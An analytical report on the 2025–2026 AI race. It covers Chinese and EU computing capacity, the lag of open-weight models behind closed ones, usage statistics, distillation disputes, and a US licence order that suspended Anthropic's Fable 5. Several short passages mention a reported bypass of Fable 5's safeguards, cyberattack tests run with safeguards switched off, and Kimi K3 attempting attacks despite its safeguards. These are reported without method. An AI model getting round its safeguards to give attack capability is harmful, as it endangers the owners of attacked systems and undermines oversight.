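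Different measures of use can also make the same centre look better or worse. Huxiu describes one in western China that cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run but had filled less than half of its racks and ran its installed servers at less than 30% of capacity. Multiplying the two gives less than 15% of the site's full capacity.

Local officials had targets for investment, racks and total computing power, but customers care about price, speed and whether their software will run. The incentives resemble those behind the local solar subsidies. Manufacturers could at least sell surplus solar panels cheaply abroad, but a computing centre in a remote county is of little use to customers who need quick answers. Many centres were designed to train large models, but most companies wanted to run existing ones. Other centres have Chinese chips that are difficult to use with software written for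 Nvidia's.

Advanced chips are scarce in China. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports shortages of advanced capacity alongside unused older capacity. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of the chips in its cloud servers were idle, and large Chinese companies have been renting capacity in Southeast Asia. Some inland sites attract customers. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and a fairly short connection to Beijing, has 12.5 gigawatts of data centres in operation or planned.

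In July 2025 Beijing began a national review of the sector. Officials were also working with the three state telecoms companies on a network to sell spare computing power, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). Such a network can direct customers to empty centres, but it cannot make weak chips more powerful or distant centres respond faster. In November 2026 surplus and shortage still existed "at the same time", according to an executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) found that towns and counties had still been competing for new data centres that summer.

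### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Union invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000. Together, the seven would have at least 600,000 chips, which is the estimated number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval.

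Governments are supposed to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. The public share would pay for computing time, so the builders would start with a guaranteed customer. This is a sensible way to avoid empty centres like China's, provided that European researchers and companies use the time. However, only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, with member states expected to match it. Most of the rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed.

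Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the EU had received no offers to build its AI gigafactories and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The EU then gave one group of projects until February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) gives the other group's deadline as 30 December. Construction is due to begin in 2027.

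The projects would reduce Europe's dependence on American data centres but not on American chips. The EU has signed letters of intent for AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the hardware, so much of the money Europe spends on catching up would go to American companies that are already ahead.

### Shortages that money does not fix quickly

American companies have far more money but face shortages too. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025) warned that a lack of electricity could delay new data centres. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The American chip industry's trade association also expects a shortage of workers, with 67,000 of the industry's new jobs, more than half, going unfilled by 2030.

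When supply cannot grow quickly, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices. Growth in spending therefore overstates growth in computing capacity. Spending comparisons with China have the same problem, because Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips may pay more for each unit of useful computing.

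### Does state support decide who leads in AI?

The spending figures are evidence against the idea that governments now decide who leads in AI. American companies pay for most of their data centres themselves, and direct government orders are small by comparison. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At full value, the contracts together equal about 0.1% of the five companies' planned spending in 2026. In China, local governments paid for much capacity that the country's leading AI developers did not want.

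Government support still matters in less visible ways. DARPA and other agencies funded AI research for decades before it was profitable, and American national laboratories helped develop the extreme ultraviolet technology in ASML's machines. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987. Without that investment, there might have been no factory capable of making Nvidia's best chips.

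Tax and energy policy affect the current data-centre boom more directly. A 2025 American law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they start using them. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can save up to $21 billion in federal tax that year, although it has fewer deductions later. Governments also influence how quickly companies can build power plants and connect data centres to the grid. Once Chinese AI developers can get enough good chips, China's support for solar and wind power may prove more useful to them than many of its computing centres.

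State support therefore helps explain which countries have the researchers, factories and electricity that AI needs, but it explains much less of American companies' large lead in computing capacity. That lead depends on investors continuing to fund it. Four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and on October 30 Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. Fitzgerald still expects the four largest spenders to invest about $1 trillion in 2027. If they cut back sharply instead, public programmes of the present size could replace only a small part of the money.

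## Competition for users of AI models

American companies have far more computing capacity than Chinese ones, but their models are only a few months ahead in quality. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's servers. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with enough chips can download and run them. In June 2026 the United States required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. This cut off customers in allied countries while Chinese developers were offering models that nobody could switch off once downloaded.

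### How a score gap becomes a time lag

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a model that scores 7 points below another is about six months behind it.

Another method measures the lag from the day a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. By this method, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. At 14 points a year, the average gap of 8 points would be almost seven months. An older Epoch AI estimate has the same discrepancy, with a gap of 7 points and a lag of three months.

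The methods give different lags partly because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 107 in July. In October an open-weight model scores 101. It is 6 points behind, or about five months at the closed models' usual rate of improvement. But the first closed model to reach 101 came out in July, so looking back to that release gives a lag of three months, which ignores how far the July model exceeded 101.

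Dividing the gap by the yearly rate has its own weakness, because a single release can change the answer. On April 20, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 6.1 points less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The estimated lag therefore rose from 5.3 months to 6.6, although by the other method it grew by only three days.

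### Why estimates run from three months to ten

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka applied the look-back method to a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model on that index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

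Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4. The lag has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Estimates made just after a release therefore show a smaller lag than estimates made just before one. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Lags also vary by subject. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. AISI found it similar to a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but only as good as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. It was therefore four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six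 to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

An average score can also hide a task that one model can do and another cannot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart. In one test of 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software, the best closed models gained full control in about 20 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get such results from those models.

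Public tests may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that these models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions may end up in the training data.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by the length of task each can complete. Its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models do. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so the lag is about 4.4 months (0.8 × 5.5).

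| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, best Chinese model | 3 months |
| Raschka | General index, best American model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026, looking back | 4 months |
| Same gap at 14 points a year | General index | 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
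| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Small differences between these figures mean little, because Epoch AI's scores change as new results come in. For example, Fable 5.1's score is 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) but 166 in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Two points correspond to about seven weeks. The larger pattern, that open-weight models are closest on general tests and further behind in long or specialised work, is more reliable.

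### Measuring who uses the models

Downloads are the most common measure of open-weight models' popularity. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. But one download may serve many people or none, and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. The count also excludes closed models.

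Paid traffic is a closer measure of actual use. Companies count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, reported in late 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had averaged about 13% of its traffic over a year. Its customers are mostly developers who like to switch models, so they are not typical users. Open-weight models have since become a larger business. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that the American hosting company Fireworks alone handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

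A model's share of traffic can be very different from its share of revenue. Suppose customers send 40 million tokens to an open-weight model at $1 per million and 60 million to a closed one at $5 per million. The open-weight model has 40% of the traffic but about 12% of the revenue.

Business surveys of AI use are hard to compare across countries. In 2025 Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI. The US Census Bureau's figure for August that year was just under 10%, but its survey included smaller firms and covered only AI used to produce goods or services. Neither figure shows whose models the firms used.

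Estimates of national AI use differ enough to change which country leads. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. That share is more than twice Microsoft's estimate for China that year and well above its estimate for the United States. The Chinese survey could include domestic apps that Microsoft misses, but it may have counted people who had only briefly tried a chatbot. A count of everyone who has used AI would also largely miss changes in how often people use it. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled.

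Availability strongly affects whose models people in other countries use. Microsoft found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had its largest market shares outside China in places such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. It also found that DeepSeek's use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. DeepSeek's app is free, which matters more where few people can afford a subscription.

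### Quality, price, control and trust

Customers who need the best results still pay for closed models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open-weight models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. Mozilla finds that both kinds of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. It also reports that one open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and list prices don't include the added cost when a model needs more attempts or tokens to finish a task.

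The market may split between open-weight and closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain in repetitive office work and closed models will dominate in coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own. Closed developers may be able to train these agents directly on user feedback. If so, more users would help them build a better product, which would attract more users. Open-weight developers learn less from their users because many run the model on their own computers.

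Local control is the main advantage of open weights. A hospital can keep its records on its own servers, and a company can train the model further for a particular job. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official American and Chinese open-weight models with versions modified by others. In every size class, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, and the gains were largest for small models. A developer that releases its weights therefore gets improvements from people it doesn't pay. Most of these developers still withhold their training data, so their models are open-weight but not fully open-source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains the distinction.

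Trust can favour either side. A customer that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not have to send data to China, but it has to rely on the model's behaviour and its own security. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. The influence of trust is hard to measure because companies may use Chinese models without saying so. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open-weight models at broadly similar rates in their papers, but that the models hardly appear in American patents. They suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from naming the models. Publication delays may also contribute, since patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing.

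### Why Chinese developers give models away

Meta popularised open-weight language models with LLaMA in February 2023, but Chinese companies now release most of the leading ones. Lambert's timeline of key models lists ten releases since the start of 2025, all of them Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss.

A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a good reason to do this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China. A Chinese developer that could not serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres can let them run its model elsewhere. But a hosting company such as Fireworks then collects much of the revenue, which the developer could have spent on its next model.

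Jin and colleagues link American restrictions with the shift to open models. They count forks, the copies that programmers make of a software project on the website GitHub before changing it. Around the time of four American policy announcements between August 2022 and December 2024, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in their Chinese series and by 0.012 in their American one. For a thousand projects, that would be 143 extra forks a week compared with 12.

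These figures show a fairly uncertain association. The researchers do not know where the programmers were, so they guess from the time of day, assigning forks made from midnight to just before 6 p.m. to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so the Chinese series includes the whole European working day and the American morning. It also covers 18 of the 24 hours. If forks were spread evenly through the day and rose by the same percentage everywhere, the Chinese series would gain three times as many as the American one. The actual difference was twelvefold, so the longer period alone probably does not explain it.

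Other events also overlap with the announcements. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the controls of December 2024, and programmers would have wanted to try it even without the controls. For the October 2022 controls, the comparison week fell during China's National Day holiday, so some of the later increase was probably people returning to work. Jin and colleagues also compare the AI projects with other software, which should remove much of any holiday effect, but the two headline figures do not include that correction. One of the four events was the signing of the CHIPS Act, which was mainly a subsidy law.

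The study's evidence on research has a similar problem. After the 2022 controls, the number of papers Chinese scientists published on ways to run AI with less computing power rose relative to the number by Americans. But the study counts papers, and China's total output of AI research was also growing quickly. The Chinese government had promoted open-source software in its five-year plan for 2021–2025, before the main chip controls. The restrictions may well have strengthened the case for open models, but China had other reasons to develop them.

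### Promoting one's own models and excluding a rival's

China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 mainly aims to spread the use of AI within China. Its targets are for AI agents and devices that use AI to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, science, public services and government, and, as Jin and colleagues note, also calls for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Such targets may help companies find customers, but they can also lead officials to report use that has little value, as happened with the half-empty computing centres.

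The United States is trying to win customers abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government can support chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The programme is closer to out-competing than to restricting, and resembles how Huawei sold phone networks with Chinese finance. A buyer of a whole package comes to depend on American suppliers at every level, so the offer's appeal depends on whether buyers trust American promises of continued access.

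American support for open-weight models has grown too. Jin and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Nvidia and other companies supporting open weights, and an Energy Department programme for open scientific models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

Several governments have restricted Chinese AI apps. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months until DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. These measures mainly address data that an app sends to China. They do not affect people who download DeepSeek's weights and run them elsewhere, and a ban on downloading or running the weights would be much harder to enforce. Bans on government devices also cover too few people to change market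 shares much, although they may influence cautious companies.

The dispute over distillation concerns what Chinese developers take from closed models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to reproduce its answers. If the answers include worked solutions to mathematics problems, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the results. The method is common and legitimate when a company uses it on its own models. American companies object when rivals distill their models without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

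OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These numbers come from a competitor and do not measure how much the material improved the Chinese models.

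Distillation could help explain why the lag is short. Copying answers takes much less computing power than discovering how to produce them, but it works only after the leader has released a model. Distillation also creates a conflict between restricting a rival and out-competing it, since a company that sells a model widely gives rivals more chances to copy it. Companies can block suspicious accounts and hide some of a model's reasoning, but paying customers still see the answers.

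### The licence requirement for Mythos and Fable

This conflict became much sharper on the afternoon of June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 had exceptional cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 was Anthropic's version for the public, with safeguards against misuse. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been out for three days.

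The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from American users, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a method that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the government published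 neither the order nor its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

The legal basis was also disputed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. That rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill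 to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

A technology company with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Even with licences, business customers might have had to control access by foreign employees and contractors, and check any software that sent requests to the models automatically, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned.

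The department began to relax the order on June 26, when it exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, another American developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

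On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after almost three weeks.

The order probably could not have done much to restrict China. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies, so the only Chinese users the order could affect were those who got around that rule, but it also affected everyone else. It may have given Anthropic time to fix the safeguards. But any benefit from withholding the models would have been temporary, because open-weight models were only about half a year behind in cybersecurity. On July 16, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by July 27. Kimi K3 was much weaker than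 the best closed models at attacking software, so a longer restriction would still have denied foreign users some real abilities, at least for several months.

The shutdown mainly hurt customers in the United States and allied countries. European politicians called it a "wake-up call" (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026), and Martindale describes similar alarm in Canada (*US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, 2026). Four months later, Reiners argued that the shutdown had increased Europe's desire for its own AI (*Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, 2026). The Atlantic Council warned American developers that, until Congress changed the law, the government could suspend their main products with little notice (*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026).

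Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments without a leading AI developer to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models as a reserve. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the American order gave America's allies a reason to prepare to use a rival's products. Satellite buyers had reacted similarly to American export rules, choosing European suppliers to avoid delays. However, political alarm is weaker evidence than lost sales, and none of these accounts shows that many customers left Anthropic permanently. Few could have found an equally capable model outside the United States.

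### One race or several

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, sees several AI races happening at once. The United States may lead in the most capable models while China leads in putting AI into factories and devices or in supplying open-weight models to developers. On this view, a single measure such as Epoch AI's index cannot show who is ahead. A country could score highest on the index and still have fewer people building on its products than its rival.

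Others think the most capable model matters most. Their best argument is that it could speed up AI research and so extend its owner's lead. A small advantage can also already be decisive in some fields. If one model takes full control of a browser in 20 of 41 tests and another never does, the first can help an attacker in ways the second can't, even if their average scores are similar. Demand for expensive closed models shows that many customers value these differences too.

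Both views can be right for different uses. A bank sorting millions of letters has little reason to pay for the best model if a cheap one can do the job, but a team looking for unknown flaws in its software has reason to pay for the best. As open-weight models improve, cheap models become good enough for more tasks, and closed developers have to find harder tasks that people will pay for. Chan's view therefore better predicts which country's models most people will use, while the best model matters more for security and research.

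The two views also imply different levels of harm from an order like the one of June 12. If only the most capable model matters, losing foreign customers for three weeks does the United States little harm, provided that its developers keep their lead. If there are several races, the greater harm comes later, when a foreign government or company choosing which models to build its systems on remembers that access to American models once stopped without warning.
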